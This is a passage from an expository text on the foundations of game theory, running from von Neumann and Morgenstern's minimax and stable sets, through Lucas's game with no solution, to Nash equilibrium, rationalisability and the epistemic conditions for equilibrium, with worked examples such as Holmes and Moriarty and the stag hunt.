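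In a 1979 study, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave 72 people a version of Allais's problem with much smaller sums. In one question, 82% chose the safe option, while 83% chose the riskier option in the other. Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko reanalysed 81 such experiments in 2022. They found that this violation of independence tended to appear with large hypothetical prizes, and that some sets of probabilities reversed it. Independence is therefore an unreliable description of behaviour, though people do not always depart from it in Allais's direction.

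The evidence conflicts on whether people regard their own departures from expected utility as mistakes. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky showed students the arguments of both Allais and Savage, and few of those who had broken Savage's rule changed their answers. In 2022 Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then gave them lotteries to choose from. Many wanted to obey the standard axioms, and when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, they often revised the choices, as Savage had done.

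## Several participants: the argument of 1944 and the solution its authors offered

Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out expected utility because they needed it for another problem. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, explains that the best way to play many games is to leave one's move to chance, and a player who does so has to compare uncertain results. Their main subject was a difficulty that remains even when everyone has ranked the results and put numbers on them. Unlike the storms that ruin Robinson Crusoe's fishing, a trading partner or a rival has plans and takes account of his.

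### Functions that nobody fully controls

Near the start of the book, von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that there was "no satisfactory treatment of the question of rational behavior", although economists already equated such behaviour with seeking the most utility or profit. They argued that there might be several ways to reach the best position, depending on what the person knew and could do. These were questions about quantities, so a description in words could not settle them. Economists who tried to write down the mathematical problem that "rational" was supposed to refer to would have found that nobody had stated it unambiguously.

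The problem first arises when people trade. Suppose Friday joins Crusoe on the island. Each spends the day either fishing or gathering fruit, and in the evening they trade. Both would rather fish, but if both do, there is no fruit. In each cell of the table, the first figure is Crusoe's utility and the second is Friday's.

| | Friday fishes | Friday gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe fishes | 12, 12 | 30, 20 |
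| Crusoe gathers | 20, 30 | 10, 10 |

Crusoe's utility is highest, at 30, in the top right cell, but he chooses only the row. Friday chooses the column, and his own maximum is in the bottom left cell. If each man does the job that could bring him his best result, both go fishing and get 12. Each is trying to maximise a function without controlling all its variables. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called this "certainly no maximum problem" and "a peculiar and disconcerting mixture of several conflicting maximum problems".

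They added that no branch of classical mathematics dealt with such problems. A maximum problem with constraints is still a maximum problem, and so is one in the calculus of variations, where one chooses a whole curve. The difficulty does not come from infinite sets or awkward functions, since it arises even in the table above, which has only four cells.

For the same reason, von Neumann and Morgenstern thought it a mistake to treat society as a larger version of Crusoe's island. If Crusoe had a thousand more tasks, his table would be longer, but the added difficulty would only be technical. Once Friday arrives, even a tiny table presents a conceptual difficulty, because Crusoe can no longer take the largest entry. The two difficulties are easy to confuse because every new participant also adds variables. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the facts Crusoe faces when he is alone "dead". A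 trader also faces prices, which result from what other people want and what they expect him to do.

Arthur Copeland, a mathematician who reviewed von Neumann and Morgenstern's book in 1945, wrote that the one-player game was "the only case where a game is settled by simple maximum considerations". He put "a strictly regimented communism" in the same class as Crusoe's island. One planner would control every variable but would still need a single function to maximise.

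Economists could reply that under free competition each trader is too small to affect prices, so he can take them as given and maximise as Crusoe does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought this might be right. They observed that physicists find it far easier to give a theory of a gas with some 10²⁵ particles than of a solar system with nine large bodies. But they wanted economists to derive the result from a theory of small groups. A large number of traders may form a few big coalitions, as workers and employers do, and the coalitions then face one another much as Crusoe and Friday do.

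### Maximising two functions at once

Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought the misunderstanding was widespread, and cited the famous slogan that society should aim at "the greatest possible good for the greatest possible number". Taken literally, this means maximising two functions at once, and the two generally do not reach their maximums at the same point. The policy that does the most good in total need not be the one that benefits the most people. Similarly, a baker who can sell 100 loaves at 1 franc, 60 at 2 francs or 30 at 3 francs cannot both charge the highest price and sell the most loaves.

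Von Neumann and Morgenstern allowed that the slogan's users could fix it by saying that one aim came before the other, or that they wanted to maximise some weighted average of the two. The baker might decide to maximise takings, which are 100, 120 and 90 francs at the three prices, and so charge 2 francs. Stating such a rule, whether for one person's aims or for several people's utilities, makes the problem an ordinary maximum problem again.

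The repair doesn't help Crusoe and Friday, however. The figures in each cell of their table add up to 50 whenever the two men do different jobs, so the total does not settle who gets to fish, and neither man is trying to maximise it. In a society, different people want different maxima at the same time, and they have not agreed on any weights.

### Why averaging over the others' behaviour is no help

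Crusoe coped with the weather by averaging, so he might try to do the same with Friday. If Friday gathers fruit with probability *r*, fishing is worth 12 + 18*r* to Crusoe and gathering 20 − 10*r*, so he should fish if *r* is more than 2/7. Crusoe needs a value for *r* to apply this rule. But Friday is doing the same calculation with a probability for what Crusoe will do, so *r* depends on the answer Crusoe is trying to work out.

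Crusoe could rely on a record of Friday's past behaviour only if Friday, like a storm, behaved the same way whatever Crusoe did. But Friday has a reason to change his behaviour as soon as he notices how Crusoe responds to him. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore denied that a participant could treat other people's actions as a matter of statistics, because the others also act on rational principles, "whatever that may mean". A definition of rational behaviour that took the behaviour of other rational people as given would presuppose what it was meant to define.

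This argument shows that Crusoe's probabilities for what Friday will do need a justification that probabilities based on weather records don't need. Crusoe can still have such probabilities, and Savage's theory, published ten years later, gives him one for anything he is willing to bet on. Theorists later had to ask which beliefs about a rational opponent are reasonable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also accepted that when people's interests run nearly parallel, the situation is close to a simple maximum problem. A general theory has to cover that case, outright opposition and everything in between.

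Von Neumann and Morgenstern also objected to assuming that everybody is rational and working out what they would all do. They wanted a solution to cover irrational opponents too. Suppose someone finds a set of rules, one for each participant, and each rule is the best one to follow as long as everybody else follows theirs. If a few people can break the rules and do better at the expense of those who keep them, it is hard to see why the rules should be called rational. And if the theory is supposed to establish that rational behaviour is better than other kinds, it must include instructions for dealing with people who behave in those other ways.

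### Holmes and Moriarty

Morgenstern had been thinking about this problem for years. His first book, in 1928, was about economic forecasting. *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, the Future of Freedom Foundation's review of Robert Leonard's history of the subject, lists Morgenstern's three objections to forecasting. Historical events are unique and too entangled for statistics to capture. People who hear a public forecast take it into account, and so may prove it wrong. People also act on what they expect others to do, which is hard to quantify. According to the review, Leonard credits von Neumann with virtually all the formal theory in the 1944 book, but Morgenstern's second and third objections already contain the difficulty that Crusoe has with Friday.

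Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem". Sherlock Holmes takes a train from London to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent and escape Professor Moriarty. As the train pulls out, he sees Moriarty on the platform and realises that Moriarty can hire a special train and overtake him. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. Each man must decide where to get off without knowing what the other will do, and if they meet, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

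If Holmes reasons that he should go on to Dover, Moriarty, who is just as clever, can follow the reasoning and go there too. So Holmes should get off at Canterbury, but Moriarty can work that out as well. Carter notes that Morgenstern suggested in 1928 that the journey was unnecessary, since the loser could be determined before it began. Morgenstern returned to the story in his 1935 essay "Perfect Foresight and Economic Equilibrium" (included in a later collection, *The Foundations of Game Theory*), where he argued that each man's guesses about the other form an endless chain that only an arbitrary decision can break.

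Von Neumann's mathematics offered a better way to break it. In the book the two authors gave Moriarty these utilities.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty's worst result is that Holmes reaches the Continent. If Holmes gets off early while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, which counts as a draw. Holmes's utilities are Moriarty's with the opposite sign, so whatever one man gains the other loses. Game theorists call such a game zero-sum.

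Copeland explained the solution by altering the game. If Moriarty had to announce his choice first and Holmes could respond, Moriarty would announce Dover and get 0, since announcing Canterbury would get him −50. If Holmes had to announce first, Moriarty would go to the same place and get 100. In the real game neither man announces anything, so if both are skilful, Moriarty's result lies somewhere between 0 and 100. Each man has an interest in concealing his choice, and the surest way to do that is to let a chance device decide, so that even he doesn't know the choice beforehand.

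Let Moriarty go to Dover with probability *q* and Holmes with probability *p*. Moriarty's expected utility is

100*qp* − 50(1 − *q*)*p* + 100(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*),

which is the same as

40 + 250(*q* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.4).

If Moriarty sets *q* at 0.6, the second term disappears, and he averages 40 wherever Holmes gets off. With any other *q*, Holmes could hold him below 40 by getting off at Canterbury if *q* is higher or staying on to Dover if it is lower. Similarly, if Holmes sets *p* at 0.4, Moriarty averages 40 whatever he does, and any other *p* would let Moriarty average more. This average of 40 is called the value of the game.

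The gap between 0 and 100 has closed. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that it always does, a result known as the minimax theorem. Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem* states it for any zero-sum game between two players who each have a finite list of strategies. The largest expected gain that one player can guarantee equals the smallest expected loss to which the other can hold himself, and each has a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for his possible moves, that achieves it. In symbols, if *K*(*q*, *p*) is the first player's expected utility,

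max over *q* of min over *p* of *K*(*q*, *p*) = min over *p* of max over *q* of *K*(*q*, *p*).

This ends the chain of guesses. Holmes could telegraph his odds to Moriarty and be no worse off, as long as he kept the result of the draw secret. It doesn't matter how far either man can follow the other's reasoning, because he would find nothing in it to exploit.

The guarantee matters more than the result against any particular opponent. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* calculates that if both men tossed fair coins, Holmes would lose only 37.5 on average, rather than 40. But if Moriarty guessed that Holmes was tossing a coin, he would go straight to Dover, and Holmes's average loss would rise to 50.

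The utilities are guesswork, and changing them can shift the odds in a surprising direction. If escaping to the Continent were worth 100 to Holmes instead of 50, and were equally bad for Moriarty, Holmes should go to Dover with probability 1/3, less often than before. Dover is now more attractive to Holmes, but Moriarty is also more likely to go there.

So each player in this kind of game does have a maximum problem. Holmes maximises his worst expected result, which depends only on his own probabilities. Wald applied the same cautious rule to choices under uncertainty. The rule seemed arbitrary for a farmer facing frost, because the weather is not an opponent. Holmes has a reason to be cautious, because Moriarty wants him to get his worst result.

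Playing these odds is still not the same as maximising expected utility against what the opponent is actually doing. If Moriarty went to Dover every time, Holmes should always get off at Canterbury and lose nothing. If Holmes sticks to his odds, he loses 40 on average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that their strategies were perfect for defence but would not in general take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes. They met their own demand that the rules should cover irrational opponents in the sense that such opponents can do Holmes no extra harm. When Holmes plays his odds, Moriarty does equally well at either station, so he cannot gain utility by choosing 0.6, and his reason for choosing it has to be the guarantee.

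In the story, as Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) recounts, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past towards Dover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Conan Doyle had given each man the more probable of his two moves, a combination with a probability of 36%. Holmes has a 16% chance of reaching the Continent and a 48% chance of meeting Moriarty, and they concluded that he is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. Carter calls this extraordinary, because Holmes will end up either alive or dead, and the 48% describes only his prospects before the journey. He takes it as a sign that von Neumann and Morgenstern had not fully absorbed their own theory. They may have been joking, but Carter is right about the principle, which also applies to the 40. Holmes will make this journey only once, so averaging has to be justified by the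 axioms of expected utility rather than by a long run of journeys.

### Three players and a circle

Holmes and Moriarty have nothing to negotiate, since whatever helps one hurts the other. With a third player, two can combine against the remaining one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern studied this in the simplest game they could find. Ann, Ben and Cleo each write down the name of one of the others. If two of them name each other, they receive ½ each and the third player pays 1. Otherwise nobody pays anything.

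Playing safe gives Ann no guidance here. The other two can always name each other, so the most she can guarantee herself is −1, whichever name she writes. The same is true of Ben and Cleo. Their three guarantees add up to −3, while the actual results always add up to 0. Who gets the difference depends on which two players come to an agreement, and the rules treat all three alike, so they favour no pair.

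To analyse such games, von Neumann and Morgenstern recorded how much each possible group could guarantee itself if its members acted together and everyone else combined against them. They could calculate this with the minimax theorem, because a contest between two opposing groups is a two-player game. In what they called the majority game, one player alone can guarantee −1, two can guarantee 1, and all three together get 0. Copeland notes that every zero-sum game for three players in which coalitions make any difference has these same figures once the scale and starting points are adjusted. He found the number of possible patterns with four players "almost bewildering".

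Two partners need not share equally, since one can pay the other for joining. A division is any list of three amounts that add up to 0, with none below −1, because nobody would accept less than she can guarantee herself. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said that one division dominates another if some group can secure its members' shares in the first without outside help, and every member prefers her share in the first to her share in the second. In the majority game only a pair can be such a group, because one player alone can't secure more than −1, and the three can't all gain at once when the total is fixed.

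Suppose Ann and Ben start with an agreement that favours Ann.

| | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Made by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | ¾ | ¼ | −1 | Ann and Ben |
| Second division | −1 | ¾ | ¼ | Ben and Cleo |
| Third division | ¼ | −1 | ¾ | Cleo and Ann |

Cleo, who is paying the full 1, offers Ben ¾ to change sides. Both gain, so the second division overturns the first. Ann then offers Cleo ¾, and the third division overturns the second. Now Ben offers Ann the ¾ she had at the start. She had been getting ¼ and he had been paying 1, so both gain and the first division overturns the third.

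All three players have transitive preferences, since each just wants more. The circle arises because a different pair makes each change. Every other division can be overturned too, because someone in it gets more than −1, which leaves the other two with less than 1 between them. Those two could form a pair, take 1, and both do better. So no division is unbeaten, and the players can't do what Crusoe could, which was to look for the plan that nothing beats.

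### The stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern responded by looking for a set of divisions instead of a single best one. They called a set a "solution" (now usually a "stable set") if it met two conditions.

- No division in the set overturns another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division in the set overturns it.

For the majority game they offered the set in which two players share equally and the third pays.

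| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Ann and Cleo | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| Ben and Cleo | −1 | ½ | ½ |

The first condition holds because a move from any of these divisions to another benefits only one player, and two must gain to overturn a division. The move takes 1½ from one player, gives it to the player who was paying, and leaves the third with the same ½ as before.

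For the second condition, take any division not in the table. At least two players must be getting less than ½. Otherwise two of them would have at least ½ each and the third at most −1, and since nobody can go below −1, the division would be one of the three in the table. The two players who are getting less than ½ can join up and take ½ each, so one of the three divisions in the table overturns this one.

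Some divisions outside the set overturn members of it. If Ann and Ben are sharing equally, Cleo can offer Ben ¾ and keep ¼, and both will gain. But the equal split between Ann and Cleo, and no other member of the set, overturns this new division, and in that split Ben pays 1. Copeland gave much the same explanation of why such bribes fail: the person offered the bribe foresees that his desertion would set off a scramble and leave him worse off in the end.

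This is a reasonable account of how experienced players might behave, but foresight is not part of the two conditions, which compare divisions two at a time. Ben has reason to fear the split between Ann and Cleo only if he expects people to return to the set after departing from it, which he can expect only if everyone already accepts the set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this circularity. Each division in the table is stable only as part of the set, and the set is stable only if people treat it as the standard.

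### Standards of behaviour

For that reason they described a solution as an accepted standard of behaviour, or an established order of society. The rules of the game are the physical background, and people add customs about who may deal with whom and on what terms. Once everyone accepts these customs, nobody can gain by proposing an arrangement that breaks them. Copeland called such a solution "an institution or a morality arising from enlightened self interest".

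The same background can support different customs. The majority game has many other stable sets besides the equal one. In each of them, custom gives one player, say Cleo, a fixed amount *c*, and Ann and Ben divide what is left in any way they can agree on:

(*a*, −*a* − *c*, *c*), for every *a* that leaves neither Ann nor Ben below −1.

Within such a set, whatever Ann gains Ben loses, and Cleo's share never changes, so no two players can gain together. If a division outside the set gives Cleo more than *c*, Ann and Ben can both do better by returning her to *c* and sharing the difference. If it gives her less than *c*, she needs one partner who would also gain by moving to a division in the set. Ann or Ben can get at most 1 − *c* within the set. If both already had at least that much, together they would have at least 2 − 2*c*, but two players can never have more than 1 between them. So if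 *c* is below ½, at least one of them will want to join Cleo. Any *c* from −1 up to, but not including, ½ therefore gives a stable set. There are infinitely many such sets, and infinitely many more in which Ann or Ben is the player with the fixed amount.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern called these solutions discriminatory. Custom, not the rules of the game, keeps Cleo out of the bargaining. Once accepted, the custom survives because no pair can profit by abandoning it. Cleo need not do badly, since she may get as much as 0.4 without bargaining.

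Copeland at first found these sets "unnatural and difficult to interpret", and preferred the equal one. He then gave a case in which one of them is the right answer. Two players each choose the number 1 or 2. If both choose 1, each receives ½, and otherwise each loses 1. Because this game is not zero-sum, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method adds a fictitious player whose payoff brings the total to zero. The fictitious player gets −1 if both choose 1 and 2 otherwise, and groups in the enlarged game can guarantee themselves exactly what they can in the majority game. But the equal stable set would have the fictitious player making deals, which makes no sense because that player doesn't exist. The set with *c* = −1 leaves the fictitious player out of the deals and lets the two real players share 1 however they like.

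Von Neumann and Morgenstern were content to have many solutions. Given what they meant by a solution, they thought it natural that the same physical facts could support several orders of society, each stable as long as people accepted it. As a definition of rational behaviour, though, their theory leaves much undecided, starting with which standard a society will have. Even if Ann knows that her society has the equal standard, she doesn't know whether to write down Ben's name or Cleo's. If she lives under a discriminatory standard, she knows to deal with Ben, but her share depends on how well she bargains.

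A game with only one solution can still leave the outcome open. Suppose someone who would sell a horse for any price above 10 meets someone who would pay up to 15. The only solution, or stable set, contains every price from 10 to 15. The two would never agree to move from one price in that range to another, because any change that helps one of them hurts the other. The theory rules out a price of 16 or a failure to trade, but leaves the choice of a price from 10 to 15 to haggling.

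Minimax gave Holmes a rule he could act on alone. In the three-player theory, the test applies to a whole society's standard of behaviour, which no individual can choose. Someone who asked what it is rational for Ann to do would learn which agreements could last among people who share certain customs. That is useful, but it does not identify an act, which a definition of rational behaviour should do.

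### The first reviewers

The 1946 preface to the second edition recommended reviews by Hurwicz and Marschak as an easier introduction to the book for economists. Both had taken the negative argument seriously. In the *American Economic Review* in 1945, Hurwicz restated it as a logical impasse. A person's rational behaviour is determinate if he can take the behaviour of others as known, but he can't take it as known if they are also to behave rationally. Hurwicz was thinking of markets with few sellers, where economists had long made do with special assumptions about how one seller would react to another. According to Quotewise, he judged that the book would have been "of outstanding importance" even if it had only exposed these gaps in economic theory, and he thought it had also begun to fill them.

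Marschak reviewed von Neumann and Morgenstern's book in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1946. He valued it less for its concrete results than for bringing the tools of modern logic into economics. E. Rowland, reviewing it in *Nature*, wrote that, according to von Neumann and Morgenstern, a person who tries to maximise his wealth doesn't control some of the variables and may not even know what they are.

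Copeland thought posterity might rank the book among the major scientific achievements of the half-century, and added that it left "much to be done". He questioned what some of the stable sets meant but did not ask whether every game had one.

### A game with no stable set

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had asked that question themselves. They accepted that a game could have many solutions, but wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence". If even one game had no stable set, the theory would need a fundamental change. They had found a stable set in every case they examined, but had no general proof.

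If the three lopsided divisions in the first of Ann, Ben and Cleo's tables were the only ones possible, no stable set would exist. A set containing only the first division would fail because the first does not overturn the second. A set containing any two would fail because one of them overturns the other. The majority game has a stable set only because players can also split the money in other ways, including equally. It was unclear whether other divisions would always make a stable set possible, especially in games with many players and many possible coalitions.

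Some games have no solution in the 1944 sense. Lucas (1968) showed this in three pages, in *A game with no solution*, with a ten-player game. Whatever set of divisions the players adopt as their standard, either one division in the set overturns another, or there is a division outside the set that none inside it overturns. Lucas had first described the game in a RAND Corporation report in November 1967, and a second report, *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, gives the proof in detail.

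Lucas came to this result through a series of games whose stable sets were increasingly odd. In *Games with Unique Solutions That Are Nonconvex*, he described an eight-player game with only one stable set, in which two divisions can both belong to the set while some compromise between them does not. He later varied the same techniques to build the ten-player game. *On Solutions for n-Person Games* (Lucas, 1968) gives a five-player game with the same peculiarity and an eight-player game in which no stable set treats players in interchangeable positions alike. The majority game has discriminatory solutions, but it also has the equal one, which treats Ann, Ben and Cleo alike. In the 1968 paper's eight-player game, a society could not have a stable standard in this sense without discriminating between people whom the rules do not distinguish.

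Stable sets are still useful after the ten-player counterexample. The 1944 analysis of the majority game holds, as does the explanation of why Ben should refuse Cleo's bribe. But von Neumann and Morgenstern had offered the stable set as a general replacement for the missing maximum, and the counterexample fails their own requirement that a stable set always exist. The minimax theorem is unaffected because it never relied on stable sets, but it covers only two players whose interests are exactly opposed. It does not apply to Crusoe and Friday, who both gain by doing different jobs.

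## Beliefs about other rational players: equilibrium and rationalisable choice

Savage's theorem seems to solve Crusoe's difficulty with Friday, since Crusoe can assign probabilities to what Friday will do and then maximise expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern denied in 1944 that probabilities could help here, but they were thinking of probabilities as long-run frequencies.

A game about two hunters, from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, tests this idea. Rosa and Tom leave home separately, and each has to decide beforehand whether to hunt stag or hare. Catching a stag takes two people, while anyone can catch a hare alone. In each cell, the first figure is Rosa's utility and the second is Tom's.

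| | Tom hunts stag | Tom hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Rosa hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Let *p* be the probability Rosa assigns to Tom hunting stag. Hunting stag is then worth 4*p* to her and hunting hare is worth 3, so she should hunt stag if *p* is above 3/4 and hare if it is below. Given *p*, this is an ordinary maximum problem. But her answer depends on *p*, and Tom, like Friday, is making the same calculation from his side. This would not matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does, but neither hunter has such a strategy.

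### Choices that fit together

In *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), the mathematician John Nash considered games with any number of players, each with a finite list of strategies, and definite payments for every combination of strategies. A best reply is a strategy that maximises a player's expected utility, given the other players' choices or the player's beliefs about them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so nobody has a reason to change.

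The hunters have two equilibria in which neither randomises. If both hunt stag, either would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to hare. If both hunt hare, either would drop from 3 to 0 by switching to stag. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunts stag with probability 3/4. Stag and hare then both have an expected payoff of 3, so neither hunter can gain by changing. Both hunt stag with probability 9/16, both hunt hare with probability 1/16, and only one hunts stag with probability 6/16.

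Nash proved that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. His concept therefore meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's demand that a solution always exist, which their own stable sets do not meet. But it doesn't determine what the hunters should do, because their game has three equilibria.

The mixed equilibrium is also strange as advice. If hares were worth 3.6 instead of 3, each hunter would have to hunt hare less often, and stag with probability 0.9. This is because Rosa's odds have to make Tom indifferent between his options, whether or not they improve her own choice. Her odds also don't protect her as Holmes's odds protected him, since she can guarantee herself 3 simply by hunting hare.

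Even when a game has only one equilibrium, it is unclear why rational people would choose it. Rosa should play her part if she expects Tom to play his, and the same is true of Tom. The game theorist Robert Aumann wrote in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987) that to many people this reasoning will sound like "a plain old circular argument: consistent, perhaps, but hardly compelling".

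### The exchange of 1982

Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (*Management Science*, 1982) that players do not need equilibrium and that each should treat the other players' moves like any other uncertain event. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted the paper.

The philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their position in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. Under expected utility theory, Rosa should maximise expected utility given her probabilities for Tom's moves, but no standard of rationality prescribes how she should arrive at them. Whether Tom is rational, and whether he thinks she is, are questions of fact, like what he wants. She should use whatever evidence she has about how he has behaved and is likely to behave. Two players can do all this and still not reach an equilibrium.

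Suppose Rosa knows that Tom hunted stag on 16 of his last 20 outings. She might put *p* at 0.8 and hunt stag. If he had done so on only 12, she might put it at 0.6 and hunt hare. With no record, she may have to rely on a hunch. Kadane and Larkey accepted that this view makes much of game theory's classification of games unimportant. It hardly matters whether there are two players or many, or whether their interests are opposed. It matters more whether they play once or repeatedly, presumably because repetition provides evidence.

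John Harsanyi, an economist who had done much of the work on games where players lack information about one another, replied in the same journal with *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*. He argued that rejecting game theory's solutions amounts to "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. He added that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

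An example with more options shows when this information is useful. Suppose each hunter can also stay at home or visit the other's house in the hope of a meal. The table gives Rosa's utilities, and Tom's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Tom hunts stag | Tom hunts hare | Tom stays at home | Tom calls on Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa hunts stag | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rosa hunts hare | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
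| Rosa stays at home | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rosa calls on Tom | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

If Rosa is 90% sure that Tom will stay at home, calling on him has an expected utility of 4.5, the highest of her four options. But if she knows that he is rational and knows his utilities, she should not expect him to stay at home, since hunting hare is always better for him. Aumann similarly criticised Kadane and Larkey for ignoring a rational player's need to consider how the others reason about him.

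In the original game, however, Rosa cannot predict Tom's choice just from knowing that he maximises expected utility. He will hunt stag if he is confident that she will, and hare if he is not. Harsanyi's objection therefore applies to the two-option game only if being rational involves more than maximising expected utility.

Kadane and Larkey keep the definition of rational behaviour but give up any general answer to what two rational people will do. If Rosa thinks there is a 90% chance that Tom will hunt stag, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that she will, she will wait for a stag alone. On Kadane and Larkey's account, neither hunter need have made a mistake. Harsanyi can hope for a definite answer, but he has to add principles about what to believe that do not follow from maximising utility. His answer is also good advice only to players who expect others to accept the same principles.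 If Rosa hunts stag because it is the rational solution in a theory Tom has never heard of, she may get nothing.

### What common knowledge of rationality rules out

Two papers published in 1984 argued that rationality restricts beliefs, but less tightly than equilibrium does. In *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, Bernheim (1984) assumed that players regard one another's choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that they all obey Savage's axioms. Common knowledge of rationality means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

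A strategy that a player can justify under these premises is called rationalisable. It must be a best reply to some belief about the other players, and that belief must be consistent with those players being rational, believing each other rational, and so on. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* credits Tan and Werlang (1984) and Bernheim (1985) with formally proving that this condition is equivalent to common knowledge of rationality.

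In the game with four options, staying at home is never a best reply, so Rosa can be certain that Tom won't do it. Calling on Tom makes sense only if he may well be at home, so she rules that out too. Tom can follow this reasoning, and he rules out the same options for himself and for her.

That leaves stag and hare, and no further reasoning can remove either. Rosa can justify hunting stag by expecting Tom to hunt stag. She can justify that expectation by supposing that he expects her to hunt stag, and so on indefinitely. The same chain with "hare" in place of "stag" justifies hunting hare, so every strategy in the original game is rationalisable. Rosa may therefore hunt stag while Tom hunts hare, and get 0, even though both are rational and their rationality is common knowledge.

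Rationalisable choices can fall outside equilibrium even when a game has only one equilibrium. In Bernheim's example, two players have four strategies each, and the only equilibrium is worth 3 to each player. One player can choose his first strategy because he expects the other to play his third. He expects that because he thinks the other player expects him to play his own third strategy, and so on around a loop. The loop includes two strategies for each player. If both players used only those and were equally good at outguessing each other, each would average 3.5, more than in equilibrium. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently reached the same conclusion that rationalisable choices need not form a Nash equilibrium.

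Bernheim rejected the idea that people settle into an equilibrium by trial and error, as prices settle in a market. He argued that players choose once, without knowing one another's choices, so nothing within the game can move them towards an equilibrium. If they know they will meet again, they are playing a different, longer game, in which they also choose a strategy only once.

Bernheim was more sympathetic to the idea that an equilibrium can stand out. If Rosa and Tom agree the night before to hunt stag, each has good reason to expect the other to keep the agreement. Tom also has nothing to gain from lying about his plans, since a hare is worth 3 to him wherever Rosa goes. Without an agreement, they may have to rely on shared habits. Bernheim used Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and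 tourists go to the Empire State Building, but a native and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to meet. Bernheim wrote that whether others will recognise an equilibrium as the obvious choice is a question "of psychology, not rationality".

### What players would have to know

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, examined what players need besides rationality to reach equilibrium. They began with an easy case. If every player is rational, knows her own utilities and knows what the others will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each player is choosing a best reply to the others' actual choices, as the definition requires.

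Players rarely know that much, so the paper's main results concern what they believe. A player's conjecture is the set of probabilities she assigns to the others' choices. With two players, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player is certain of both players' utilities, of the other's rationality, and of the other's conjecture.

For example, suppose Rosa thinks there is a 90% chance that Tom will hunt stag, and Tom thinks there is a 10% chance that she will. If she knew his conjecture and knew that he was rational, she would be certain that he would hunt hare, and could not keep her 90%. With this knowledge, she can give a positive probability only to choices that are best for Tom given his conjecture, and the same applies to him. Only three pairs of conjectures meet this condition: each hunter is certain that the other will hunt stag, each is certain that the other will hunt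 hare, or each thinks there is a 3/4 chance that the other will hunt stag. These are the game's three equilibria.

This also gives the mixed equilibrium a more natural meaning, because each hunter makes a definite choice instead of rolling dice, and the 3/4 describes the other hunter's uncertainty about that choice. But the result does not guarantee that the hunters will coordinate. If both conjectures are 3/4, stag and hare are equally good for each hunter, so Rosa may hunt stag while Tom hunts hare, which is not an equilibrium even though their beliefs form one.

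The two-player result does not assume common knowledge. Aumann had earlier written that common knowledge underlies all of game theory, but he withdrew the remark in this paper. In one of the paper's examples, the players' actions form an equilibrium even though one player thinks there is an even chance that the other is irrational.

With three or more players the requirements are stricter. The players must still know each other's utilities and know that they are all rational. They must also have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs, and their conjectures must be common knowledge.

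One of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples shows that agreement about each individual's choices does not guarantee equilibrium. Rowena and Colin each choose heads or tails. Rowena wants the coins to match, and Colin wants them to differ. Matt can take a sure 2, or bet that the coins match and receive 3 if he is right. In the only equilibrium, Rowena and Colin each choose heads with probability 1/2, so the bet is worth 1.5 and Matt takes the sure 2. In the example, everyone agrees that Rowena and Colin are each equally likely to choose heads or tails, but Matt has information that makes a match 75% likely. The bet is therefore worth 2.25 to him, and he rationally takes it.

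The conditions are sufficient for equilibrium but not necessary, since people can also reach one by accident. Aumann and Brandenburger recognised that knowing another person's beliefs is a demanding requirement. As a case where this might hold, they suggested a car buyer who knows which statistics about customers the salesman has seen, and so knows what he expects of her, though they did not want to make too much of the example. The hunters could learn each other's beliefs by talking, but then they could also simply agree to hunt stag.

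### A common prior and correlated equilibrium

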